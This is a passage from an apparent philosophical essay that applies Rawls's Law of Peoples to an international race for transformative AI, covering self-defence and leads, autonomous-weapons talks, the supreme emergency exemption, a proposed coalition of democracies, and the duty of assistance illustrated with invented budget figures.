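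Defenders of a lead can reply that being second is less safe with AI than with nuclear weapons. If AI speeds up the development of its successors, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If that comparison holds, the country behind could not deter the leader, however many of its older weapons it kept.

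This is a good reason to want some lead over an outlaw state, especially since nobody can tell exactly how far a secretive rival has got. But the rival can use the same reasoning, and so can every country that fears the leader. A lead of a few months protects the leader against mistakes about its rival. A lead of several years needs a much stronger justification, because it leaves all other peoples, including the leader's allies, unable to defend themselves.

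AI differs from nuclear weapons in another way that should help weaker countries. A nuclear weapon protects its owner only by threatening others, but AI can find and repair the flaws that an attacker would use. The leading state could share many of these repairs with other well-ordered peoples without giving them its strongest models. If it kept even its defences to itself, other countries would have reason to doubt that its purpose was defence.

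### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Peoples would have to limit particular uses of AI rather than ban it altogether, because the same kinds of system guide drones and help doctors. Rawls expected that just and decent peoples would find it "relatively easy" to control weapons of mass destruction. An attempt to limit one military use of AI shows that the actual world is far from meeting that expectation.

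In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss weapons that can choose and attack targets without direct human control. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Instead, they agreed to continue work until 2028 on a possible international instrument, without committing to make it binding. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that more than 100 states wanted a treaty. But the convention works by consensus, and Russia drew out the talks while the United States also opposed binding rules.

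*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) notes that the reluctant countries were those that already have the technology. Behind the veil of ignorance, no party would know whether its people had it.

An American official could still appeal to Rawls, who lets peoples keep the weapons they need to hold back outlaw states. Russia is an outlaw state on any reading of his definition because it invaded Ukraine. That is a good reason not to disarm alone but a weak one to refuse binding rules, because rules can let states respond to violators. Many of the states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits chemical and biological warfare, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A treaty could also regulate autonomous weapons without banning them, for example by requiring a human commander to answer for each attack or by forbidding systems that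 cannot tell soldiers from civilians, a distinction Rawls already demands of any army (§14.1).

Ukraine relies heavily on drones to defend itself, yet it was among the countries that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. It evidently did not think its urgent claim to self-defence ruled out a treaty.

The consensus rule also gave Russia a veto over rules that well-ordered peoples might want among themselves. They could avoid the veto by following Rawls's suggestion to form separate alliances on particular issues. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the convention, as governments did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines after talks under the convention had failed to produce a ban. The treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, but other peoples could use it to judge both countries' conduct.

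### The supreme emergency exemption

Sometimes a government admits that it is breaking a rule but says it has no choice. Rawls accepts one such plea in war, the *supreme emergency exemption*, a name he takes from the American political theorist Michael Walzer. In certain special circumstances, it sets aside civilians' normal protection from direct attack (§14.3).

His example is Britain after the fall of France in June 1940. Britain was alone and had no other way to break Germany's superior power, so he considers its bombing of German cities "arguably justifiable". The emergency lasted at least until the Soviet Union had beaten off the first German assault in 1941, and he allows that it might have continued until the end of the Battle of Stalingrad in February 1943. The danger was exceptional because Nazism threatened civilised life everywhere and constitutional democracy itself. Even so,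 the bombing had to promise some substantial good, not a doubtful marginal gain. The ban on torturing prisoners stayed in force throughout. By February 1945, when the Allies bombed Dresden, the emergency was clearly over.

The United States never faced such an emergency in its war with Japan. American leaders reasoned that the atomic bombs would shorten the war and save their soldiers' lives. Rawls believes the war was effectively over by 6 August 1945, the day of the Hiroshima bombing, but says his argument does not depend on this. In his view, a liberal democracy had to offer Japan negotiations before taking such drastic steps. He calls the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki great wrongs, and says practical reasoning about means and ends "justifies too much, too quickly" (§14.5).

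Read literally, Rawls's supreme emergency exemption excuses nothing in an AI race, because it concerns whom an army may attack once a war has begun. A state leading the race could not use it in peacetime to justify taking over a neighbour's networks or manipulating its elections. In a war against a regime like Hitler's, it might excuse an AI-assisted attack that harmed civilians directly, but only under the conditions that would excuse bombing them.

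A government might try to extend the exemption to running an AI system that might cause a disaster abroad, arguing that a rival would otherwise build one first. As in Rawls's case, foreign civilians would bear the danger, although the government would be risking their lives without targeting them. To meet his conditions, it would need to face a rival comparable to Nazi Germany, have no other way of stopping it, and have good grounds for expecting the gamble to work. A country that is half a year ahead has other options, such as using part of its lead for safety work and offering the rival an agreement.

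It is also odd for a leading AI power to plead emergency. Britain could do so because its enemy was stronger. A leading AI power is the stronger side, so its position is closer to that of the United States in 1945, which Rawls does not exempt. Its position would come close to Britain's only if a regime like Nazi Germany were about to overtake it decisively.

Some people reject the exemption altogether. Rawls notes that Catholic doctrine forbids intentionally killing innocent people as a means of attacking an enemy state, whatever is at stake. He calls this view intelligible but thinks a statesman responsible for a democracy cannot follow it.

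Rawls's own example, Britain's bombing of German cities, shows how hard his conditions are to apply. In August 1941 the Butt Report, prepared for the British government, found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them. So during part of the period Rawls excuses, the British had poor grounds to be sure that the bombing would do substantial good. A government that claims an emergency in AI should have to show its evidence to people who do not share its interest in winning.

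Rawls thinks a statement of just war principles would have been ignored in 1945, because bombing civilians had by then become accepted practice. He concludes that citizens and armed forces have to absorb the limits on war before a crisis begins. Governments that expect a contest over AI therefore have reason to declare in advance, while they can still think calmly, which measures they would not use to win it.

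### A coalition of democracies

The most developed argument for an AI lead that would eventually benefit everyone comes from Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would also profit from it. In a June 2026 policy essay, he proposes that democracies form a coalition to build AI according to their common values. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another, reject AI-powered repression, and help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

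Amodei's later essays put more weight on caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies in democratic countries should coordinate limits on the pace of AI progress, and that democratic governments should then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. In his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but that the United States should pursue cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. He also announced that Anthropic would delay its next training run by at least six weeks, as Puel reported in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (2026).

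Much of the June proposal is close to Rawls, who also wants peoples to keep their independence, cooperate on defence, promote human rights and withhold cooperation from outlaw states. An alliance open to the whole world fits his long-run aim better than a permanent bloc would.

The coalition's treatment of countries that do not join is harder to defend. In one passage Amodei would have members deny the AI supply chain to "adversaries", but in another they would deny it to everyone outside the coalition. He also wants staying out to become "less and less attractive". Rawls permits well-ordered peoples to put such pressure on outlaw regimes, but nothing in his text permits it against a well-ordered people that prefers to stay neutral. If India declined to join because it wanted to trade with both sides, it would still have a claim to fair terms. The coalition could meet this objection by refusing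 supplies only to outlaw states and to countries that would pass the goods on to them.

The entry standards could also exclude decent peoples. Any people that honours human rights should be willing to reject mass repression. But joining would also require safeguards similar to those Amodei proposes for the United States, including a right to AI advice for anyone facing adverse government action. A decent people might protect its members in some other way. If access to advanced AI depended on copying liberal institutions, the coalition would be offering the kind of incentive Rawls opposes.

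Whether self-defence justifies seeking a lead also depends on the size of the lead. According to Bauschard, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because slowing further could let those projects pull ahead. If the lead is six to seven months, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about a fifth of it. Amodei's reasoning is recognisably an argument from self-defence, but the danger is a Chinese lead, and parity would be enough to avert that. The wish for a lead "as large as possible", which Qian attributed to him, needs a further argument, such as the one about AI speeding up its own development.

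Amodei accepts limits on how democracies may win. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he wrote in a January 2026 essay that they should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The dangerous tools he names include swarms of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In June he called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, but saw a legitimate case for using them against foreign aggressors such as Russia. Rawls would add that foreign soldiers and civilians also have human rights, and that a people should fight in a way that shows the enemy what kind of peace to expect (§14.1).

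### Whether the pursuit of dominance creates the threat

Critics object that a coalition seeking an overwhelming lead would provoke the conflict it fears. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Xi Jinping has already called the proposal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times described it as a way to preserve American hegemony. China has an interest in making this accusation, but a plan that would keep China behind gives the accusation some basis.

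The danger may be greatest before the lead is secure. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. China might fear that an overwhelming American lead would end its chance to act.

Suppose a rival values getting its way in a conflict at 100, expects to lose 30 by fighting, and thinks it has a 40% chance of success today. Fighting now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 30, or 10. The rival does better to fight if it expects terms worth only 5 once the leader is secure, and better to wait if it can count on terms worth 20. The leader is equally strong in both cases, so the rival's choice depends on how it expects the leader to behave.

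The coalition's promise of shared benefits could therefore help to prevent a war, but only if the rival believed it. A promise to share after winning is hard to believe, because the winner would no longer need anyone's agreement. Arrangements already in place are better evidence. A modest example is the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. Joint inspections or a share in setting the rules would be stronger evidence.

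A critic in the magazine Current Affairs attacks Amodei's earlier name for the coalition, "entente", a word that recalls the alliances before 1914. The critic argues that once the world has divided into two armed blocs, a small incident can draw in everybody. The blocs of 1914 were fairly evenly matched, whereas the coalition is supposed to end up far ahead, so the comparison applies better to the years before it gains that lead, when a rival might still hope to win.

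None of this shows that a liberal people should let an outlaw state take the lead. Bauschard himself thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression. The critics object to seeking far more strength than that, and to leaving a rival with nothing to gain from the result.

### When other peoples may resist the leader

The measures Rawls allows against outlaw states apply to any state that becomes one, including a leading AI state that used to be a liberal people. Other peoples could condemn it in a common forum, refuse to cooperate with it and exclude it from joint projects. They can take ordinary precautions, such as developing their own AI, buying from several countries or forming a defensive alliance, before there is proof that it is an outlaw.

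Force requires much stronger justification. Under Rawls's note on oppressive terms (§5.2), a high price for a model would not justify a war. War would plausibly be justified if a state threatened to cut off the systems that keep another country's hospitals running unless it got control of that country's army or elections. Rawls's note is about liberal peoples, but decent peoples have the same right of self-defence, so it would be strange if the note did not apply to them too.

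Rawls does not discuss a leading state that has made no demand but is about to become unstoppable. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, addresses this case. It describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a condition in which states are deterred from aggressive bids for sole dominance in AI because rivals would sabotage any such project. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. The paper argues that such a project would endanger rivals whether it succeeded or failed, since success could let one state dominate the rest and failure could mean an AI that nobody controlled.

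This is plausible as a prediction about how powerful states would behave, but as a permission to attack it goes beyond what Rawls allows. None of his principles forbids a people to get ahead, and if the prospect of dominance were enough to justify sabotage, any fast-rising country would be a legitimate target. His test requires a reasonable belief that the leading state's policies are expansionist. That belief is easier to justify if the state openly seeks global dominance, and harder if it accepts limits and inspection.

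The danger of an uncontrolled AI is different because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Rawls has no rule for it. Under the rule against exporting danger, a leading state that ran grave risks and refused all outside checks would wrong other peoples, who could respond with pressure and sanctions. The right of self-defence might extend to using force if a disaster was imminent and nothing else could prevent it. Those who used force would still have to spare civilians as far as possible, including any who work in a targeted data centre or depend on it for medical care.

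Deterrence by sabotage also protects mainly the countries that could carry it out. Barbados could not threaten an American or Chinese project, so its safety would depend on the leading state's rivals, whose interests might differ from its own. In Rawls's terms this is a balance of forces, and it would last only as long as the leading state's projects remained vulnerable.

Rawls gives the right of self-defence to societies that are not aggressive and honour human rights, so the strongest rival, if it is an outlaw state, seems to have no such right, even against a leader that makes oppressive demands. This consequence is awkward, but the leader would still have duties to the rival's population. Rawls holds that civilians are not responsible for their rulers' wars, and that the victors must grant a defeated society a well-ordered government of its own, though they may limit its foreign policy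 for a time (§14.2). The Law of Peoples would therefore not allow a leader that won an AI race against an outlaw state to keep that state's people in permanent subjection.

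## Deciding who is owed assistance and when the duty ends

A leading state that follows every rule of restraint may still owe help to others under the eighth principle, the duty of assistance. Kamminga (2018) points out in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's Duty of Assistance* that Rawls's 1993 essay listed only seven principles and treated assistance as a matter for nonideal theory. In §§15 and 16 of the 1999 book, Rawls explains which societies have a claim to help, what the help is for and when it may stop.

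### Which societies count as burdened

In §15.1 Rawls says that burdened societies lack the political habits, the trained people and, in many cases, the materials and equipment that a well-ordered society needs. He does not define them by poverty, and he says some are not poor.

By this definition, an oil-rich country could be burdened if nobody trusted its courts and its members had no influence on the government, while a much poorer country with working courts and fair elections would not be. Maffettone (2017), in *Rawls' Duty of Assistance*, makes this point against critics who read the duty as poverty relief. Rawls sorts societies by their institutions and foreign policy, so the duty helps poor people only where their institutions are also bad.

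Poverty still matters indirectly. In a note to §4.2, Rawls defines basic needs as roughly those that citizens must meet to take advantage of the rights, liberties and opportunities of their society, and he counts economic means among these needs. A government that cannot pay its teachers and judges may therefore have a claim to help. A poor democracy has no claim under the eighth principle merely because it is behind in AI or because its citizens earn a hundredth of what citizens of the leading state earn.

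Rawls thinks a society's troubles usually come mainly from its politics. He conjectures in §15.3 that, apart from marginal cases, no society has so few resources that it could not become well-ordered under reasonable government. His examples are Japan, which has few natural resources and has done very well, and Argentina, which has many and has had serious difficulties. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's study of four famines between 1943 and 1974, in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. Sen found that food production had not fallen far enough to cause a famine under a government that cared about everyone's well-being and had a reasonable system of support.

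Critics object that trade rules and colonial history also shape how countries fare. Maffettone answers by separating two claims that Rawls tends to conflate. The first, that a country's own institutions fully determine its economic growth, is hard to believe. The second is that a society's initial wealth and resources do not determine whether it can become well-ordered. Maffettone thinks Rawls needs only this weaker claim, and only for a world in which most societies follow the Law of Peoples.

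### The target and the cut-off

Rawls models the duty on *A Theory of Justice*'s principle of "just savings", which concerns how much each generation must save for later ones. Each must save enough to establish just institutions and make a worthwhile life possible for all citizens. After that, net saving may fall to zero, and the society only has to maintain what it has. It may keep getting richer, but justice no longer requires it to.

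In §15.4, Rawls says the *target* of assistance is for a burdened society to be able to manage its own affairs reasonably and rationally, and eventually join the Society of Peoples. The duty ends at the *cut-off*, when the society reaches that target, even if it is still relatively poor. In §16.2, he calls assistance a principle of transition and uses the cut-off to argue against redistributing income between peoples indefinitely. He supports this with two examples of countries whose wealth diverges because of their own choices.

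Kamminga objects that the analogy with savings is strained because a generation saves for its own people's descendants, whereas assistance goes to strangers who are responsible for themselves. He concludes that the analogy can explain why the duty ends but cannot show that it exists. This seems right, and Rawls offers little other support for the duty. He says in §15.5 that well-ordered peoples want all societies to be well-ordered, at first because such regimes are peaceful and later because cooperation has taught peoples to care about one another. That explains why they might want to help, but it doesn't establish a duty to do so.

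### A constructed example

These invented figures show how the target and the cut-off work. A burdened society has 20 million people. Sustaining its basic institutions (courts, schools, clinics, police and elections) costs $1,500 per person each year, and the society can raise $1,100 per person. The gap is $400 per person, or $8 billion a year.

Suppose the leading state has a national income of $30 trillion. The $8 billion gap is then less than 0.03% of its income. If transformative AI raises that income tenfold, the same gap is less than 0.003% of it, but under the eighth principle the burdened society can still claim no more than before.

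But the leader's share of the bill could grow. Rawls gives no rule for dividing the cost among well-ordered peoples. If they divided it by national income, and the leader had 20% of their combined income, it would pay $1.6 billion a year. If its income then grew tenfold while the others' stayed the same, it would have 71% of the total and pay $5.7 billion a year.

The payments also end once the society passes $1,500 a head. If its own resources grow by 3% a year and nothing else changes, that happens after 11 annual payments totaling about $48 billion. At 1% growth, it would happen after 32 payments.

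Rawls warns in §15.3 that assistance is seldom as simple as the arithmetic in the example. Money is often essential, but "merely dispensing funds will not suffice" to correct political and social injustices, and there is no easy recipe for changing a political culture. Suppose officials in the burdened society steal a third of every budget. To get $1,500 a head to schools and courts, donors would have to add $23 billion to the $22 billion budget, and officials would take $15 billion of the total. An honest government would need only $8 billion in aid.

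### What AI could do to societies that now manage

The test for who is owed assistance stays the same as AI advances, but the list of countries that meet it may change. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimates that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. The study uses a model of the world economy in which several sectors adjust to one another over time, and it accounts for differences in countries' exposure to AI, preparation for it, and access to data and technology. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not remove it.

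They also expect AI to weaken one of the forces that spread growth between countries. When a rich country becomes better at making goods for export, its wages and local prices normally rise, which makes poorer countries' products more competitive. AI may raise productivity most in services that countries do not trade, which would make this adjustment smaller.

The result depends on how much AI raises productivity, which economists disagree about. In an article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the IMF team contrasted Daron Acemoglu, who warns that the gains may be disappointing on complex tasks that depend on context, with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect automation and faster generation of ideas to speed up growth.

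*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reaches a similar answer by a different method. It combines each industry's reliance on knowledge work with each country's readiness to adopt new technology, across 56 economies and 16 industries, and finds that advanced economies are likely to gain more in the short run. Many emerging economies gain less because they are less prepared and because more of their output comes from industries that AI affects little. One weakness is that the measure of exposure uses American data, and a bank or a clinic in a poor country may do quite different work from its American counterpart.

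The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) report *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) says that AI could add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, and nearly $1 trillion to the output of the ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia over a decade. But countries start from very different positions. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* says that two in three people in some high-income economies already use AI tools, compared with close to 5% in many low-income countries. Forecasts of a technology's effects can also go badly wrong. In *The Next Great Divergence*, his slides on the UNDP report, Schellekens (2025) first recalls that Thomas Edison expected motion pictures to make books obsolete.

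These estimates show unequal gains, which do not make a society burdened in Rawls's sense. If AI adds half as much to a low-income country's growth as to a rich one's, the poorer country is still better able to pay its judges than before. It would gain a claim to assistance only if AI made it worse off in absolute terms or damaged its institutions in some other way. The estimates also concern AI with fairly modest effects. Transformative AI could do much more harm, most plausibly through its effects on jobs, tax revenue and public order.

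*AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (Georgieva, 2024) reports that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. These figures may understate the risk to poorer countries because they are based on the work people do and don't account for who pays for it. A call centre in Manila can lose business when a bank in Chicago starts to use AI, whatever the Philippines does.

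Sen found in his work on famines that people can go hungry while there is plenty of food if they lose their income and nobody replaces it. Rawls remarks that there would be massive starvation in every Western democracy without schemes to help the unemployed. Rich countries have such schemes, but many poor ones could not pay for them if a large part of the workforce lost its wages in a few years, and hunger could follow.

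Women might lose most, because UNDP reports that their jobs in the region are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's. Rawls puts great weight on women's status in §15.3, where he credits the Indian state of Kerala with lowering its birth rate by giving women education, property and a part in politics. If AI took away much of women's paid work, it could undo one of the few changes that he thinks reliably help a burdened society.

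Lost tax revenue could turn a society that now has enough resources into a burdened one. Suppose an invented country, also of 20 million people, has $1,600 a head each year and needs $1,500. Foreign AI replaces its main export services, the profits go to companies that pay tax elsewhere, and its resources fall by 15% to $1,360 a head. This leaves a gap of $2.8 billion a year, although its politics are no worse than before. It may soon have trouble keeping order too, as unemployment rises and it cuts the pay of police and teachers.

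AI could also move countries in the other direction by making government cheaper. UNDP reports that a digital service in Singapore cut the time new parents spend on paperwork from about 120 minutes to 15. If AI reduced the cost of basic institutions in the burdened society from the first example by 27%, to $1,100 a head, the gap would close without a transfer of money.

### Whether the duty revives

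Rawls says that the duty of assistance holds "until all societies have achieved" liberal or decent institutions, and that further assistance is not required once a society reaches this target. On the simplest reading, a country that reached the target in 1990 and later fell back has a new claim, because his definition of a burdened society refers only to its present condition. Rawls also says in §15.2 that savings and assistance both aim to "realize and preserve" just or decent institutions, and "preserve" would mean little if the duty could never return.

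It is less clear whether well-ordered peoples must act before a society collapses. *A Rawlsian dual duty of assistance* (Seleme, 2010) argues that they must. Seleme derives assistance from the *natural duty of justice* in *A Theory of Justice*, which requires everyone to support existing just institutions and help create those that do not exist, at least when this is not too burdensome. Applied to peoples, this becomes a duty both to help foreign societies become well-ordered and to help them stay so. He thinks Rawls overlooked the second part, and he applies it to the foreign debts of developing countries.

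The difference affects when help is owed. Suppose the country with $1,600 a head loses $60 a year. On a strict reading of Rawls, it has no claim until the second year, when it falls below $1,500. On Seleme's reading, the leader could owe help in the first year if the decline was foreseeable and the country could not stop it alone. Early help is also likely to cost less, because it is easier to keep a civil service going than to rebuild one after its best people have left.

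Kamminga discusses two defenders of Rawls, David Reidy and Huw Lloyd Williams, who justify the duty of assistance as a form of insurance. Representatives behind the veil of ignorance know that their own society might one day become burdened, so it is rational for them to agree that well-ordered peoples will help any society in that position. Reidy would exclude societies that clearly brought their troubles on themselves.

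Kamminga rejects the argument for several reasons. Rawls does not make it, and he does not withhold help from societies that caused their own problems. Well-ordered peoples can already rely on one another in emergencies, so they are extremely unlikely to become burdened. Kamminga also thinks it perverse that the argument would make the duty stronger as the peoples' own risk of becoming burdened rises.

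Transformative AI weakens the objection about likelihood, since one technology could ruin many countries' export industries within a few years, and parties could reasonably want more protection against a likelier danger. Such a disaster would also hit many peoples at once, leaving few able to pay for assistance. Parties who foresaw this would want the duty to bind the leading AI state above all, since it would be the most likely to have the money.

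The insurance argument gives weaker support for assisting societies that have never been well-ordered because, as Pogge objected when Rawls added the duty, no party could turn out to represent one of them. If insurance were the only ground for assistance, the leader would owe help to a democracy that AI had impoverished but nothing to a society that had never had a decent government, even if people there were worse off. Rawls makes no such distinction, so the argument is best taken as a reason for the duty to revive, and the rest of the duty needs some other support.

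Helping a society that falls back also differs from compensating it. In §4.5 Rawls adds that the duty of assistance should take account of the unjustified effects of cooperation that peoples have to correct. Kamminga objects that this mixes a duty to help people in need with a duty to repair harm. Assistance would bring the invented country from $1,360 back to $1,500 a head, at a cost of $2.8 billion a year. Compensation for the whole loss would bring it back to $1,600 and cost $4.8 billion. A richer country that fell from $2,500 to $1,700 would have no claim to assistance but might have one to compensation.

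Losing customers to a better product is not in itself a wrong, so compensation would be due only if there were some further unfairness, such as a leader's attempt to monopolise the market. Rawls does not say how to recognise an unjustified effect.

### Whether every society has enough talent

The cut-off depends on Rawls's assumption in §16.3 that every society's population has enough human capabilities, in kind and number, to realise just institutions. He means potential capabilities, so the assumption is consistent with his remark that burdened societies lack human capital. A society may have few trained judges but many people who could become judges. If some societies lacked even the potential, they could never reach the target and the duty towards them would never end.

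The assumption that a society can find the people it needs to govern itself is plausible for ordinary institutions, except perhaps in very small countries. Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, can find honest magistrates and good teachers, but it might not find anyone who can tell whether an AI system that sorts its tax returns has a hidden flaw. If governing well comes to require such skills, small societies may have to pool them, as some already share courts and central banks.

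A harder problem is that talent may no longer earn anything. Japan became rich with few natural resources because foreigners bought what its workers made. If AI did most of the work that poor countries sell, a society could have honest officials and educated citizens but almost nothing to tax. Even Maffettone's weaker claim, that initial wealth does not determine a society's political prospects, would then be doubtful, because the society could not pay for just institutions despite having the talent to run them.

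Rawls did not foresee such a case. The society would need help every year, perhaps permanently, so the duty would have a target but no practical cut-off. Permanent payments would also undermine the aim of letting a society run its own affairs, since the payer could always threaten to stop. One solution would be to give the society an income-earning asset, such as a fund or a share in computing capacity. A 4% annual return on $70 billion would provide the $2.8 billion a year that the hypothetical country needs, and the duty could then end.

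AI might instead supply the expertise a society lacks, for example by helping nurses diagnose illness or clerks draft contracts. This would make Rawls's assumption easier to satisfy. But a government that could not check or replace the system that drafted its laws would hardly be managing its own affairs. A fair test of whether it had reached the target would be whether its people could overrule the AI, and could keep the institutions running if the supplier withdrew.

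### How much donors must give up

People who agree on the goal of assistance can still disagree about how much helpers must sacrifice for it. Navin (2013), in *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?*, thinks the goal is ambitious but the duty may require little sacrifice. Rawls says almost nothing about how much it requires, so Navin compares it to *mutual aid*, the duty in *A Theory of Justice* to help someone in need. Neither duty depends on past dealings or shared institutions, and Rawls says mutual aid no longer applies when the helper's sacrifice would be considerable.

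Navin then argues that peoples have a fundamental interest in their self-respect, which depends partly on recognising their way of life as their own. Assistance therefore cannot require rapid and radical changes to that way of life. He doubts that it could oblige Switzerland or France to open their markets to cheap food if this would destroy farming that is central to their national identity, or oblige rich countries to relax their immigration rules. Yet opening markets and relaxing immigration rules may be among the most effective ways of reducing poverty. Financial aid would demand less of rich countries. Navin cites the economist Jeffrey Sachs's estimate that $100–200 billion a year would meet basic needs in poor societies and build the institutions to go on meeting them. A 20% share for the United States would be $20–40 billion, and it already gave almost $29 billion in aid in 2009. But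 Navin says that financial aid beyond modest amounts tends to do little good or even harm.

If Navin is right, a leading state whose income has grown tenfold cannot refuse to give money on grounds of cost. It could refuse other kinds of help to protect its way of life, but that would be hard to defend while it was letting AI transform work, education and much else at home. Navin also allows that the duty can require gradual change, and that no nation is entitled to an unjust way of life. His comparison of assistance with mutual aid is questionable too, because Rawls compares assistance with just savings, a duty that can require a generation to give up a good deal for people it will never meet.

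Maffettone, by contrast, argues that the duty demands too much. If a society's political culture determines whether it is well-ordered, well-ordered peoples have to change the political culture of every burdened society. They may lack the resources, since Rawls does not assume that they are rich, and they do not know how to do it. They could hardly do it without imposing their own choices on people who may not want them. Giving only advice would avoid these problems, but Maffettone expects it to achieve very little.

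His solution has two stages. Well-ordered peoples would first make sure that everyone's basic human rights are fulfilled, which is easier to check and needs fewer reforms than making a society well-ordered. They would not need the burdened society's approval to do this. They would then offer it advice, resources and incentives to become well-ordered. The first stage is hard to reconcile with Rawls's view, since he rules out force against burdened societies. The incentives are easier to reconcile with it, because Rawls objects in §11.3 to paying other peoples to become more liberal, and a burdened society could accept the incentives and become decent instead.

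A lead in transformative AI would change how much each of Maffettone's three problems matters. The leader would have plenty of resources, and it might know more about how institutions develop. But the danger of imposing its own choices would be greater, because a country able to redesign another's schools, courts and public debate in a few years would be tempted to do so. Respect for the other society would therefore limit the leader's duty more than cost would.

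Others think the target is too low. Tasioulas (2005), in *Global justice without end?*, accepts that assistance should have a target and a cut-off, but objects that donors can meet Rawls's target by helping a society to become merely decent. He thinks the duty should continue until the society respects a right to an adequate standard of living, which is more than a right to subsistence. In his view, Rawls was wrong to use the same short list of human rights both to decide when outsiders may intervene and to set the target of assistance. A short list makes sense for intervention, which is dangerous, but assistance can reasonably aim higher.

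In the first invented example, suppose that an adequate standard of living costs $2,500 per person instead of $1,500. The gap rises from $8 billion to $28 billion a year, and still does not depend on the leader's income. The real difference may be smaller, because Rawls's definition of basic needs already goes beyond subsistence, and Navin reads it as including health care and education. But Tasioulas is surely right that helping someone requires less justification than coercing them.

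In *Duties to Burdened Societies*, a doctoral thesis at Durham University, Pedersen (2016) argues that the duty is more demanding than its defenders assume, even if one accepts their view that justice between countries is limited. He questions their views on what basic human rights include, when a country stops being burdened, and how much weight national self-respect should carry. He also tests the claim that domestic institutions are the overarching cause of development in 102 countries, using a statistical method that looks for combinations of conditions necessary or sufficient for an outcome. He adds that past injustices, colonial or otherwise, affect what rich countries owe now. Navin agrees, and thinks that duties to repair past wrongs may require the radical changes that assistance cannot. If part of a leader's wealth came from such wrongs, paying its share of the $8 billion would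 not fulfill its duty to repair them.

Kamminga notes that only well-ordered peoples bear the duty of assistance, so a self-interested country might avoid it by never becoming one. A country that led in AI and behaved as a state, in Rawls's sense, would then owe less than one that behaved well. The better reading is that such a country fails Rawls's standards both by not being well-ordered and by withholding assistance. Its citizens can use the eighth principle to see what a decent foreign policy would include, whether or not their government has one.

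Those citizens may have urgent claims of their own, particularly if AI has taken their jobs. Seleme (2023), in *Las fronteras de la justicia distributiva*, considers the worry that a state committed to justice at home would have nothing left for foreigners, and draws his answer from just savings. In *A Theory of Justice*, what a generation must save for its descendants limits what it may spend on itself, including on its poorest members. If assistance worked the same way, the leader would set aside a fixed amount for it before dividing the rest at home. Setting aside $8 billion out of $300 trillion would make little difference to its own unemployed.

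## Choosing how to assist: access, resources or money

A leader that can easily afford its share of $8 billion a year still has to decide what to send. Rawls gives three guidelines in §15. A society does not need wealth to be well-ordered (§15.1), so a donor should not judge success by how rich the recipient becomes. Political culture matters most (§15.3), so help achieves little if it leaves the courts and officials unchanged. Assistance should end with the recipient managing its own affairs, so donors must not act paternalistically (§15.4).

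AI widens the range of things a donor can give. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines *benefit sharing* as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's benefits. It divides these efforts into sharing the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns.

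One motive they describe is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. This is close to Rawls's third guideline but can require more. A country can govern itself without building its own AI, just as most countries govern themselves while buying their aircraft abroad. By Rawls's standard, it needs to be able to refuse a system it dislikes and to keep its institutions running if a supplier leaves.

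### Money

Money is the most flexible form of help. The burdened society in the first invented example was $400 per person short of the cost of its basic institutions, and money can cover that shortfall directly. AI closes that gap only if it makes the same services cheaper.

Donors who give money face a difficult choice about who should receive it. If they pay the government, corrupt officials may take a share. If they pay citizens directly, they bypass those officials, but also the courts and schools that the duty exists to support. Paying citizens might still improve institutions indirectly, because a government that wanted the money would have to tax its citizens and provide something in return. But Dennis and colleagues note that people may reasonably object to outsiders deciding how to allocate resources within a country, especially when the sums are large. In the example, aid would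 pay for more than a quarter of the society's basic institutions.

Rich countries could tax AI profits and raise their aid budgets, but most give less than the United Nations target of 0.7% of national income. In 2023 only five of 31 exceeded it. At 0.7%, a leading state with a national income of $30 trillion would give $210 billion a year, 26 times the whole gap in the example.

The *windfall clause*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI companies commit to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a certain share of the world's economic output. They would commit before anyone knows which company will get rich.

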